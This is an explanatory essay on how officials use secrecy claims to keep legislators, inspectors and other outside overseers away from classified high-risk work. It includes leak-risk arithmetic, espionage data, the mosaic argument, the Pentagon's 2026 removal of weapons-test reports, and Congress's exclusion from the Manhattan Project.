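# Secrecy claims as grounds for excluding outside oversight of classified high-risk technical work

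## What the secrecy claim says and whom it keeps out

Governments do some of their most dangerous technical work in secret to keep rivals from copying or defeating it. This work includes designing nuclear weapons, testing military aircraft, writing ciphers and, more recently, building AI into intelligence and targeting. A mistake can kill people, so legislators, judges, scientists and inspectors ask to examine the work. Its managers often reply that they cannot let outsiders look because the secrets would get out.

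The secrecy claim is the assertion that an overseer must stay out, or be told less, because access would expose protected information. Outside oversight means scrutiny by people who do not answer to the managers of the work, whether or not they hold security clearances. Much of the dispute concerns cleared outsiders, whom the government has vetted and trusts with secrets but who take no orders from the programme.

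Written out, the claim is an argument in four steps:

1. The work holds information that an adversary wants and could use to do harm.
2. Every additional person who learns it adds some risk of a leak.
3. The harm to expect from that added risk exceeds the benefit of the overseer's scrutiny.
4. So the overseer stays out.

An official can assert the first two steps and stop there, and it will sound like a complete case. The conclusion needs the third.

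### Levels, clearances and compartments

Most American classification rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that checks how agencies classify. A statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers some nuclear information. Nearly everything else rests on executive orders, which a president can rewrite without Congress.

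The order sets three classification levels. Information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with a written delegation may make the original decision to classify. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 such delegations for fiscal 2024, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Many more people classify derivatively, by carrying existing markings into new documents or following a written guide.

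A clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see material at a given level, but it does not entitle them to see any particular file. *Access to Classified Information*, a separate White House order, also requires an employee to have a "need to know", meaning that they require the information for an assigned task. Whoever holds the information judges whether the person asking has that need. This is sensible between colleagues, but when an overseer has no separate legal right of access, it gives the people being overseen the first decision about who may oversee them.

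Compartments restrict access further. Each is a body of information with its own access list, so a Top Secret clearance alone is not enough to see it. The best-known form outside intelligence reporting is the special access programme. Only the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence or their principal deputies may create one, unless the president authorises someone else. They must find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level would not protect it, and must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. The Defense Department acknowledges that some of these programmes exist and conceals the existence of others. Separate rules govern which members of Congress are told about them.

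### Where each step can fail

The first step fails when the information would not help an adversary. On paper, the order guards against this. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt. The official also may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment.

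Officials have been looser in practice. In the 1990s, Congress set up the bipartisan Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its members included a former CIA director and a former head of the spy satellite agency, so the panel was unlikely to be hostile to secrecy. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) concluded that officials were still classifying much information without a national security reason. It put the number of new classification actions in 1995 at 3.6 million, just under 400,000 of them Top Secret. Nearly three decades later, ISOO was still reporting "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification" to the president.

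ISOO's inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they reviewed. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the most common error, a missing list of sources, has little bearing on whether the content deserved protection. Their review of nine classification guides is more relevant. Eight were deficient, and three either gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader, so someone working from one of those three cannot explain what harm a leak would do.

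So a classification stamp is poor evidence for the first step, though any given secret may still be serious. The Moynihan Commission wanted "zero tolerance" for leaks that would expose human sources, cripple signals or imagery collection, or help terrorists. The executive order exempts "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction" from its normal time limits. The first step is about as safe as such a premise can be for a bomb design, but it may well be false for the same programme's accident record or budget, which are often what an overseer wants to see.

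Two provisions of the order complicate this. One lets officials classify a compilation of harmless items if together they reveal something that no single item does. This is the official form of the mosaic argument, and it lets a manager concede that each page is harmless but still refuse to share the file. Under the other, a leak does not automatically declassify information, so information can stay classified even after the adversary has it and the first step has failed.

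The second step has official backing. The Federation of American Scientists (2014) reported a review by the White House budget office which warned that growth in clearances exposed secrets to "an increasingly large population" and urged the government to reduce the 5.1 million people then holding them. The total had dropped to just over 4 million by the end of fiscal 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). These totals cover the whole system, but the case against admitting an overseer depends on the marginal leak risk, which is the risk that person adds to the existing risk from everyone who already knows. The risk added by five inspectors would be different in a programme of thousands than in a programme of twenty, and estimating that difference is a separate task.

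The Moynihan Commission found that the main threat came from trusted insiders who already held clearances and turned to espionage later in their careers, usually out of personal trouble and greed. A cleared overseer is one more insider who might do this, but every engineer and manager on the access list might too, and keeping the overseer out does not reduce that risk. The commission also described loyal officials who routinely leaked classified material to win policy disputes. A manager could fairly argue that legislators, who also have policy disputes, might leak for the same reason.

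An overseer whose checks include security can lower the risk of a leak. When ISOO reviewed security training at five agencies in fiscal 2024, it found that only one was actively cutting off access to classified systems for staff who had skipped required training.

The third step requires comparing two quantities, but the classification system mostly measures one of them. The commission complained that officials decided what to classify on damage alone, and wanted them to weigh the costs and benefits of secrecy as well, including how vulnerable the information was and what it was worth to an adversary. The 2009 order allows that the public interest in disclosure may outweigh the need for protection in "some exceptional cases", and it refers such questions to the head of the agency that classified the information. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of "Properly Classified"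 Information* (2016) points out that the order provides no formal way to raise such a question.

The potential harm from disclosure can be very large. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, quoted a former official who said careless declassification could lead to the loss of cyber exploits, relationships with foreign governments, and lives. Anyone who dismisses the secrecy claim has to address these harms. But they are harms of publication, and a cleared overseer who reads a file in a guarded room hasn't published it. When weighing the risk of giving that overseer access, the harm of publication has to be multiplied by the probability that they leak the file.

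The commission's remedy was a statute that would have made officials weigh the benefit of disclosure when setting classification standards. It stated that nothing in it authorized withholding information from Congress. Members of Congress who had served on the commission introduced the Government Secrecy Act, a bill that the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* describes. Some twenty years later, a witness told Congress, in testimony posted on the blog Unredacted, that most of what the commission recommended had never happened.

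Even if all three premises hold for full and immediate access, they do not establish the case for total exclusion, because there are alternatives, such as delayed access. Under the order, information stays classified for ten years by default if the classifier cannot name an earlier date, and for up to 25 years if its sensitivity requires it. An overseer might therefore be admitted once the material is no longer sensitive. Access that late would be useful for history but would do little to prevent an accident. Delays also happen without being planned. The panel that hears declassification appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO attributed more than half of them to agencies that had missed their deadlines.

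The remaining possibility is conditional access, which the order applies to ISOO itself. An agency head may limit who at ISOO can see a special access programme to the director and one other employee, or, for extraordinarily sensitive programmes, to the director alone. If an agency thinks that showing ISOO some category of information would pose an exceptional risk, it must justify a refusal in writing to the president within 60 days, and ISOO has no access to the information in the meantime. At least in this case, the drafters treated complete exclusion as too serious for an agency to decide alone.

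### The kinds of overseer

Every secrecy claim excludes particular overseers, who differ in what they would have contributed. The table lists typical cases, but individual oversight bodies vary with the law or contract they operate under.

| Overseer | Independence from the programme | Technical expertise | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | High, though party loyalty intrudes | Usually thin | Cuts funds, passes laws, compels testimony |
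| Court | High | Thin; leans on the parties' experts | Orders disclosure or a remedy, once somebody sues |
| Inspector general | Partial: inside the department, outside the programme | Strong in audit, mixed in engineering | Investigates and reports; managers decide what to fix |
| Expert panel | Depends on who picks the members | High | Gives advice, then usually disbands |
| Standing inspectorate | High if it has its own mandate and budget | High, and grows with time | Ranges from recommendations to shutdown orders |
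| Foreign inspector | Very high | High | Reports breaches to other states |
| Public, including press and scholars | Complete | Scattered, sometimes excellent | Votes, sues, publishes |
| Independent evaluator | Weaker where the developer controls access | High in testing | Mostly the findings it is free to publish |

The strength of the leak argument also depends on who would receive the information. Anything told to the public will almost certainly reach the adversary, and a foreign inspector may report to the government from which the programme is hiding. Neither is true of a cleared legislator or a cleared panel of physicists, so a manager's good reasons for refusing a newspaper do not justify refusing them.

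In an essay for Just Security, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks criticized the two most powerful overseers of American national security. Congress has thin staffing, limited expertise and politics to contend with, and the courts largely defer to the executive. She also counted foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies as overseers, though they are rarely listed as such. They have information or infrastructure that the federal government needs, and many are already obliged to keep its secrets. Where they already know the secret, letting them oversee the work should therefore add little risk of a leak. Their independence is more doubtful, since a company may want the next contract and an ally has interests of its own.

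### Dangerous work and the double black box

Secrecy around a reactor or aircraft programme can do more harm than secrecy around a trade negotiation, because it can hide not just a bad bargain but a fault that kills people who never knew the programme existed and so could not object or move away. In open engineering, rival laboratories, insurers, regulators and journal referees have some reason to look for such faults. Restricting the work to a classified compartment excludes most of them at once, leaving a small group of people who have the same employer and often the same assumptions.

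Deeks made the general version of this point in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. She argues that secrecy reduces the number of people who work on a policy, which can make the policy worse and later help officials conceal mistakes. Her example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident, in which the Johnson White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She argues that Congress would probably not have given the president such open-ended authority to use force in Vietnam if more officials and legislators had known the truth. This is a judgement about what might have happened in a political decision, so it makes the mechanism plausible for technical work but doesn't show how often secret engineering goes wrong for lack of critics.

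Danger also strengthens the case for secrecy. If a weapon design could kill bystanders by accident, someone who obtained it could use it to kill far more people deliberately. High risk therefore makes outside review more valuable and a leak more harmful, so it cannot settle the third step by itself.

AI makes classified decisions harder to oversee in a way that access alone does not solve. Classified decision-making is already a black box to outsiders, and many AI systems are black boxes even to their users and programmers, who cannot trace how the system reached a recommendation. Deeks calls this combination the double black box, in which overseers cannot see the decision and the officials who made it cannot fully explain it. Government lawyers may be unable to tell which factors an algorithm used or whether its training data was lawfully obtained. Responsibility for an error is hard to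 assign because it is spread across developers, contractors and operators. She notes that a similar problem arose without AI when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how certain surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises them.

A defender of secrecy could use part of Deeks's argument against her. By her own account, congressional committees with access to highly classified programmes have had persistent trouble understanding the technical ones. If so, the benefit in the third step shrinks, and a manager may ask why anyone should accept even a small risk of a leak to inform an overseer who will not understand the material. That is a fair objection to an overseer without expertise, but it is much weaker against a cleared outsider who has it, and several of Deeks's proposals are meant to supply that expertise. In the Just Security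 essay, she suggested a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff and a national security subcommittee. She also suggested a statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one that governs covert action.

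## How to test a claim that oversight would leak secrets

A manager who keeps an overseer out for fear of a leak is predicting that giving the overseer access would make an adversary more likely to learn something harmful. The manager should be able to write that prediction down as a leak threat model, which states what could leak, to whom, by what route, how likely that is and what harm would follow. The document can itself stay secret, so the sensitivity of the subject is no excuse for not having one.

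### The questions to ask

The questions below run in order, because a bad answer early on can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What exact information would the overseer see? "The programme" is too vague. A blueprint, a radar frequency, an agent's name and an accident log carry different risks, and the overseer may need only the log.
2. Which adversary wants it? A rival state may gain nothing from a crude method that would help a terrorist group a great deal.
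3. By what route would it travel from the overseer to the adversary? A foreign service might recruit the overseer, or the overseer might talk carelessly, lose a laptop or publish too much. At an AI company the fear may be theft of a model's weights, which an evaluator who only sends the model questions never holds.
4. What does the adversary already have, from its own research, its spies, its satellites or earlier publications?
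5. How large is the marginal leak risk from admitting this particular overseer?
6. What harm would follow, and for how long? Staff can change a leaked password within the hour, but nobody can take back a bomb design.
7. Which safeguards would cut the risk? The programme could provide a guarded reading room, black out names, admit fewer overseers or make them wait.
8. What does it cost to go without the oversight? Faults, waste and lawbreaking may continue for years, and the manager has the least reason of anyone to raise this.

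A secrecy claim cannot be assessed until the manager making it can say what information is at stake and who wants it. If the adversary already has the information, a leak can do little more than confirm it, though confirmation may still be useful to them.

In an invented example, a manager writes that "admitting the committee would endanger sources and methods." An outsider can't test a claim that vague. The manager could instead write that the test log contains a radar frequency, that a foreign service could recruit one of the five staff who would read it, and that the service could then jam the radar for the two years needed to replace it. The committee could then offer to read a copy of the log without the frequency. If the manager still refused, the radar would not be the real reason, or at least not the only one.

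### An invented calculation

Every figure in this calculation is invented. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, and that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. If N people know the secret and each has a yearly leak chance of p, the chance that at least one of them leaks it this year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For 5,000 people that comes to about 39.3%, even though each of them is very reliable. Now admit M overseers, each with a yearly leak chance of q. An overseer's leak makes a difference only in a year when no insider leaks, so the added risk is

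(1 − p)^N × [1 − (1 − q)^M]

The table gives results for 20 overseers, first assuming they are as reliable as the insiders and then assuming they are 50 times as likely to leak.

| People already inside | Reliability of the 20 overseers | Yearly risk without them | Yearly risk with them | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Same as insiders | 39.3% | 39.5% | 0.12 points |
| 5,000 | 50 times as likely to leak | 39.3% | 45.1% | 5.8 points |
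| 30 | Same as insiders | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| 30 | 50 times as likely to leak | 0.3% | 9.8% | 9.5 points |

The expected harm depends on how many percentage points the overseers add to the risk, and 20 equally reliable overseers add similar amounts in the two programmes, 0.2 points in the 30-person programme and 0.12 in the other. The manager of the 30-person programme seems to have a much better case only because the same overseers raise the risk there by two thirds. The size of the programme matters much less than whether the overseers are as trustworthy as the insiders, and a manager who says they are not should have evidence about these particular people.

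Suppose that a leak would do $10 billion of damage. In the small programme, 20 equally reliable overseers would then add about $20 million a year in expected leak damage. They would offset this by cutting the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points, which a good inspectorate might manage. If each overseer were 50 times as likely to leak, the expected damage would be about $950 million a year, and they would have to cut the chance of that accident by 95 points. No inspectorate could do that unless the accident was almost certain without it.

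The secrecy claim is strong when the overseers are much less reliable than the insiders, or when nobody can vet them. It is also strong when the secret is short enough to memorize and the adversary doesn't already have it, could use it quickly, and would do permanent damage with it. The date and place of a planned raid meet most of these conditions, but the claim holds only until the raid is over. After that, an overseer can read the whole file.

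Safeguards also change the result. If the small programme admits two of the unreliable overseers instead of all 20, the added risk falls from 9.5 points to about one. A manager's objection to a committee of 20 therefore doesn't by itself justify refusing a delegation of two.

The arithmetic ignores the ways leaks can be linked. A single break-in to the programme's computers could expose everything, however many people have access. The arithmetic also counts everyone equally, although a cleaner with a badge knows less than the chief designer. A careful threat model would count only those who know the particular secret, and in a programme of thousands that number can be closer to thirty.

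### How often secrets really get out

The weakest part of any such calculation is the leak rate. The best-known attempt to estimate one comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would soon have come to light. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gave the chance that a secret comes out within t years, if a constant number of people N know it, as

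L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The chance that any one person gives the secret away in a year, by accident or on purpose, is p. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person does so in a year, which Grimes treated as a constant rate of exposure. For large groups, this gives a lower figure than the simpler formula, such as 32.5% instead of 39.3% in the first year for the invented 5,000 insiders.

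Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out. PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, gave a rate of about four in a million per person per year, based on 30,000 people over six years. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gave almost the same rate, based on 6,700 people over 25 years. The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests gave a rate about 60 times as high, based on 500 people over six years.

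Grimes used the lowest of the three rates so that his estimate would favor the conspirators. At that rate, the chance of a secret coming out within five years stays below 5% only if no more than about 2,500 people know it. For ten years, the limit is about 1,250.

A reader of the journal, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the model went wrong when the number of conspirators changed over time. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out fell, which is impossible because an exposure can't be undone. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, accepted the point and replaced the formula for changing numbers with one that adds up the risk year by year. The results for constant numbers, on which the original paper's conclusions rested, did not change.

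Another commenter in the same thread objected that three cases were too few to support a general value, especially as one gave a rate more than 50 times the other two. No correction could fix this. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a reasonable defence of the paper's conclusion about faked moon landings, which would have needed hundreds of thousands of people to keep quiet. It doesn't help much in deciding whether to admit 20 inspectors, whose chance of leaking in a year is about 1 in 12,000 at the lowest rate and 1 in 200 at the highest. Grimes's own later work has not narrowed that range with new data. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected model but took the same best-case rate from the earlier paper.

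The sample is also skewed because all three secrets came out. Secrets that people kept could not be included, which makes the leak rate look too high. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought other assumptions outweighed it. The PRISM case, for example, counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing of the programme, and this makes the rate look too low. Nobody knows which error is larger.

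The biggest difficulty for a leak threat model, though, is that Grimes measured exposure to the public, which is what a whistleblower wants. A spy wants only the paying government to know. All three of his cases also involved conduct that somebody inside thought was wrong. Before Frederic Whitehurst exposed the FBI laboratory, he wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. An outside overseer with access to the laboratory might have given him somewhere else to report his concerns, making a public leak less likely. This is speculation about one case, but a model that counts each overseer only as another person who could leak leaves out this possible benefit.

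The risk of espionage has to be assessed with separate data. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a report for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which studies how the Defense Department vets its staff, counted 209 Americans. They include people convicted in court and others against whom there was clear evidence, such as those who fled or died before trial. Most passed or tried to pass secrets to a foreign government. The count also includes some who leaked to the press, broke export laws or worked as unregistered foreign agents.

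Across her three periods, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance when they began, 95 of them at Top Secret or above. Another 62 held none, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Of the 62 without a clearance, 34 still relied on the authorised access of a current or former insider. Twenty-one had an accomplice with access, ten relied on their own memory of classified information, two had kept material after losing their access, and one used an accomplice's memory.

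A clearance does not guarantee loyalty, in an overseer or an engineer. Ana Montes became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba for 17 years, and the atomic spies of the 1940s worked inside the project they betrayed. The risk also continues after people leave, because former overseers and retired engineers still remember the secrets they learned.

Herbig's latest period, 1990 to 2015, includes 37 people who held a clearance when they began spying, or about 1.4 new spies a year. Dividing that by the roughly four million Americans who held clearances in 2016 gives a rate of about one in 2.8 million per year, far below the invented one in 10,000. This estimate is best treated as a floor. The number of clearance holders changed over the period, and most of them never see anything a foreign service would pay for. The count also leaves out spies whom nobody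 has caught, and catching them can take a long time. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn worked for Cuba for three decades before they were caught.

Herbig sorted the spies' employment into military, civil service, contracting and jobs unrelated to espionage. None of these categories separates inspectors, auditors or congressional staff from other employees, so no one can tell from the figures whether overseers betray secrets more often than engineers do. Legislators have sometimes leaked secrets, and a manager who expects a particular committee to leak can cite its record of leaks. Without such a record, the fairest starting assumption is that overseers who have passed the same vetting are about as reliable as insiders.

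### When the evidence is itself secret

Sometimes the manager has evidence but can't show it. An intercepted message might show that a foreign service is trying to recruit committee staff, and publishing the message would reveal the interception. An outsider then has to decide how much weight to give evidence they can't read.

One thing the manager can do is state the conclusion in words with agreed meanings. American intelligence agencies already have such words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standards for written analysis that the director of national intelligence issued in 2015, gives each expression of likelihood a range:

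| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive treats confidence, meaning how well the evidence supports a judgement, separately from the likelihood of the event. Analysts must not put both in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them. A manager could say that an attempt to recruit the staff is likely, and then add that confidence is low because the judgement rests on one source. Both statements are useful to an outsider and don't reveal who the source is.

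The scale is too coarse for some secrecy claims. A "remote" chance means between 1% and 5%, but in the invented example, 20 equally reliable overseers added between 0.12 and 0.2 percentage points of risk. A manager who calls that risk remote overstates it at least fivefold, probably without meaning to. When the harm would be catastrophic, the difference between 1% and 0.1% can change the decision, so the manager should give a number, however rough.

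The quality of the source also matters. Military intelligence officers in NATO countries grade the source with a letter and the information with a number, because a source's record doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. An overseer can ask for these grades without learning the agent's name. It also helps to know whether the source saw the event directly, whether anyone independent has confirmed the information, and how old it is. An intelligence service's attempt to recruit legislative staff in 1985, for example, is weak evidence about today's staff.

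The manager who says that scrutiny is too dangerous is often the one whose work would be scrutinised. The claim may still be true, but the manager's word alone should count for less than that of someone with nothing to lose. One check is to look at whom else the programme has let in. If it gave 20 new contractor employees access last year without writing a threat model, its managers did not think that 20 more vetted people were an unacceptable risk, and they would need to explain what makes 20 inspectors different.

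The strongest check is for a cleared third party to review the secret evidence and say publicly whether it supports the claim. The reviewer should know the technical subject and be independent of both the programme and the excluded overseer. The reviewer should also see the underlying reports, because a summary by the programme's staff would carry the same bias as the claim. The reviewer can limit the public verdict to whether the evidence exists, whether it concerns these particular overseers, and whether it justifies keeping them out.

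A manager might also refuse the reviewer on the same ground. But at the invented leak rate, one reviewer adds at most 0.01 points of risk, so the manager would need a far better reason than for the original refusal. The more serious weakness is that reviewers see only what the programme gives them, so they can judge the evidence in the file but may never learn of a document that somebody left out.

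### The mosaic argument

The mosaic argument, that harmless items can do harm in combination, is the hardest secrecy claim to test because it lets a manager avoid saying which information is dangerous. The idea is sound. In a hypothetical case, a rocket fuel order, a block hotel booking and a road closure notice, each meaningless alone, could together reveal the date and place of a missile test.

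*The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Yale Law Journal, 2005), by David Pozen, examines how agencies used the argument in response to requests for records under the Act. Pozen accepted that the theory was basically valid, but he objected that agencies had pressed it harder after the attacks of September 11, 2001, making claims that nobody could disprove. He also thought the theory invited abuse and could cover far too much. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

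The difficulty Pozen identified comes from the form of the argument, which sets no limit on what officials can withhold because any document might be the missing piece. A person requesting a document also cannot show that no adversary could combine it with other information.

A manager can make the argument testable by telling at least a cleared reviewer what an adversary would learn from the whole set that it couldn't learn from the parts, and which piece the adversary still lacks. If an adversary already has most of the pieces, withholding another helps only if that piece adds something. Someone can also test the argument by giving a team only the public material and seeing what it can work out. This used to take skilled analysts a long time. If AI now lets adversaries do it quickly, the department can do it quickly too, so an official who cites AI as the reason for withholding should be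 able to produce the result of such a trial.

The argument changes when the overseer is cleared, because a cleared overseer would not publish the pieces. An auditor who reads across many compartments might assemble a picture that no single engineer has, and the auditor's notebook would then be worth more to a spy than any one file. That worry is legitimate, but it is a better reason to keep the notebook in the programme's own safe, or to split the work among several auditors, than to have no auditor.

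### The weapons-test reports withdrawn in July 2026

The Pentagon has used the mosaic argument to justify limiting public oversight. On July 30, 2026, Amy Henninger, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from her office, which judges whether new weapons work before they go into mass production. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), published in The Straits Times, the department said that adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the department issues only after an FBI background check.

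The department's reason has some basis. The reports often describe where weapons fall short and how hard they are to maintain. An adversary who fed 25 years of them into an AI system could trace which faults persisted and which weapons shared them. Analysts could always have done this by hand, but AI makes it easier, so more adversaries can do it, more often.

The published explanation still leaves most of the test questions open. The department named neither an adversary nor a weapon, and it gave no example of a profile that anyone had built. The claim is weakest on what adversaries already have, because the reports had been on a public website for years and any competent intelligence service would have copied them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the department had removed the links but that the files were still on the department's website on August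 17. POGO (2026) then put copies online itself. Removing the old reports therefore protects very little from a foreign government and mostly inconveniences the journalists, scholars and voters who used the links. The argument is stronger for future reports, which no adversary has yet read.

Officials had done something similar after the September 11 attacks. They briefly took the reports off the website, also citing a need to limit circulation, but kept giving paper copies to news organisations.

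Congress had also decided by law that the public should see these reports. One statute requires the office to give Congress an annual report that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". Another requires the Pentagon to make the reports it owes to Congress available to the public. POGO concluded that the removal appeared to violate federal law, and its policy director, Greg Williams, told Bloomberg that he did not see how the department could get around such plain language without involving Congress. POGO campaigns for publication, so its legal reading is not neutral. Still, the wording it quotes puts the burden on the department to justify what is in effect an exception to Congress's decision.

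The department replied that it had not restricted access for "defence partners". It said it had moved the reports to a secure site so that only authorised people supporting the defence mission could read them. This would answer a complaint that contractors and military staff had lost access, but the people complaining were outside the department, and the reply does not help them.

Other decisions from the same period bear on the department's interest. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the testing office, citing cost. Military Times reported that the office's staff fell from 126 to 30 and its budget by nearly 80%. POGO reported that the number of programmes the office oversaw dropped from 251 to 152. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the number removed at 90. Earlier in 2026, officials also blocked publication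 of the GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter, for the first time in more than 20 years, by labelling it "Controlled Unclassified Information".

All of these steps reduced what outsiders could learn about faulty weapons, and fear of AI does not explain the staff cuts. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, called it "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before they proposed a $1.5 trillion defence budget. None of this proves that the AI explanation is a pretext, since a department can cut an office to save money and also worry sincerely about adversaries' use of AI. But it gives outsiders good reason to ask for the department's evidence before accepting its conclusion.

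The harm from less oversight is easier to see in the case of the weapons testing office than in a secret programme. Before Congress created the office in 1983, soldiers received weapons that nobody had tested properly, including the M16 rifle, which POGO says failed in combat. In 1986 Congress put the office in charge of live-fire tests, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. The office's annual reports and a separate GAO review were the public's main unclassified sources on major weapons, including the $1.6 trillion F-35 programme. In June 2026, the GAO warned that the push to field new weapons would outpace the now smaller office's ability to catch problems before the weapons reached troops.

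Withdrawing a whole report is also a crude safeguard when the dangerous details can be removed. The GAO removed such details from a review of munitions stocks in September 2026. It issued a classified report on September 24, and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* noted that the public could at first see only the title, number and date. Even the title disclosed "persistent shortages". The GAO then published a public version. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says* reported that its main advice was for the department to write an overall munitions plan and put one office in charge of it. Readers learned what was wrong and what the auditors wanted done, while the classified details stayed classified. The testing office could likewise move any dangerous passages in future weapons-test reports into a classified annex.

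At Henninger's 2025 nomination hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked her to promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible. Henninger answered, "Yes, Senator. To the maximum extent possible." In August 2026, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth about the removal and asked for answers by August 26. On August 31, POGO still described the reports as hidden and directed readers to its own copies.

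## The Manhattan Project and the legislators it turned away

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion, and its managers turned away legislators who wanted to know where the money was going. Unlike the Pentagon's critics in 2026, who could cite a statute entitling them to the missing reports, members of Congress in 1943 had no such statute, and most did not know the project existed. Historians have since read most of its records and can compare the leaks its managers feared with those that happened.

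### Truman's inquiry

Senator Harry Truman of Missouri chaired a committee that investigated waste and corruption in war production. In June 1943 it began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building the Hanford plutonium works. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*.

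Stimson telephoned Truman on June 17. The blog post *Truman* (2005) reprints part of the transcript from Michael Stoff's documentary history of the project. As soon as Stimson called the Pasco plant "part of a very important secret development", Truman told him that he didn't need to say another word. Truman explained that he had asked because his committee had heard that someone was stripping machinery from an unused plant in Minneapolis and installing it at Pasco, which looked like waste. Stimson replied only that the Pasco plant had a "unique purpose". In the published excerpt, Truman didn't ask for the accounts, suggest that someone else check them, or set a date to raise the matter again. The Department of Energy mentions one condition, that Stimson would take full responsibility for the project.

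The secret was serious. Twelve days later, *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943) stated that solving the problem was of the utmost importance to national safety. But Stimson had told Truman that only "two or three men in the whole world" knew about the plant. Perhaps he meant that only they knew the whole plan. Even so, scientists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, were already working on the design, and Soviet officials had informants in the project's laboratory at Berkeley. The FBI and Army counterintelligence had known about the Berkeley leak since February, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

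Truman was somewhat indiscreet too. In July 1943 he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a former senator who had become a federal judge in Spokane, that the land was for a plant connected with a secret weapon and a terrific explosion. The letter undercuts the Energy Department's statement that Truman did not know the project existed until Roosevelt died. It also partly supports Stimson's caution, because Schwellenbach had no part in the project.

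The committee later tried to send someone to Pasco, and the War Department refused. In March 1944 Stimson wrote in his diary that Truman was a nuisance and untrustworthy. On April 25, 1945, Stimson and Groves had to explain the whole project to Truman, who had been president for less than two weeks.

### Seven informed legislators

At first, the project used money that Congress had approved for other purposes. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said that the Army told a congressional committee it was going to move some funds around, and the committee did not ask why.

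By 1944 the project needed too much money for that. In February, Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and two other House leaders. Stimson and Bush briefed four senators in June. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson described how this small group got $800 million through Congress under the heading "expediting production". One senator learned of his briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Stimson asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage debate. Edmondson searched the record of the floor debates and found nobody who had questioned the item.

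The leaders could decide whether they trusted Marshall and Bush, but without technical staff to advise them, they could hardly judge whether the project was well run. One of the senators, Elmer Thomas, recalled that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting.

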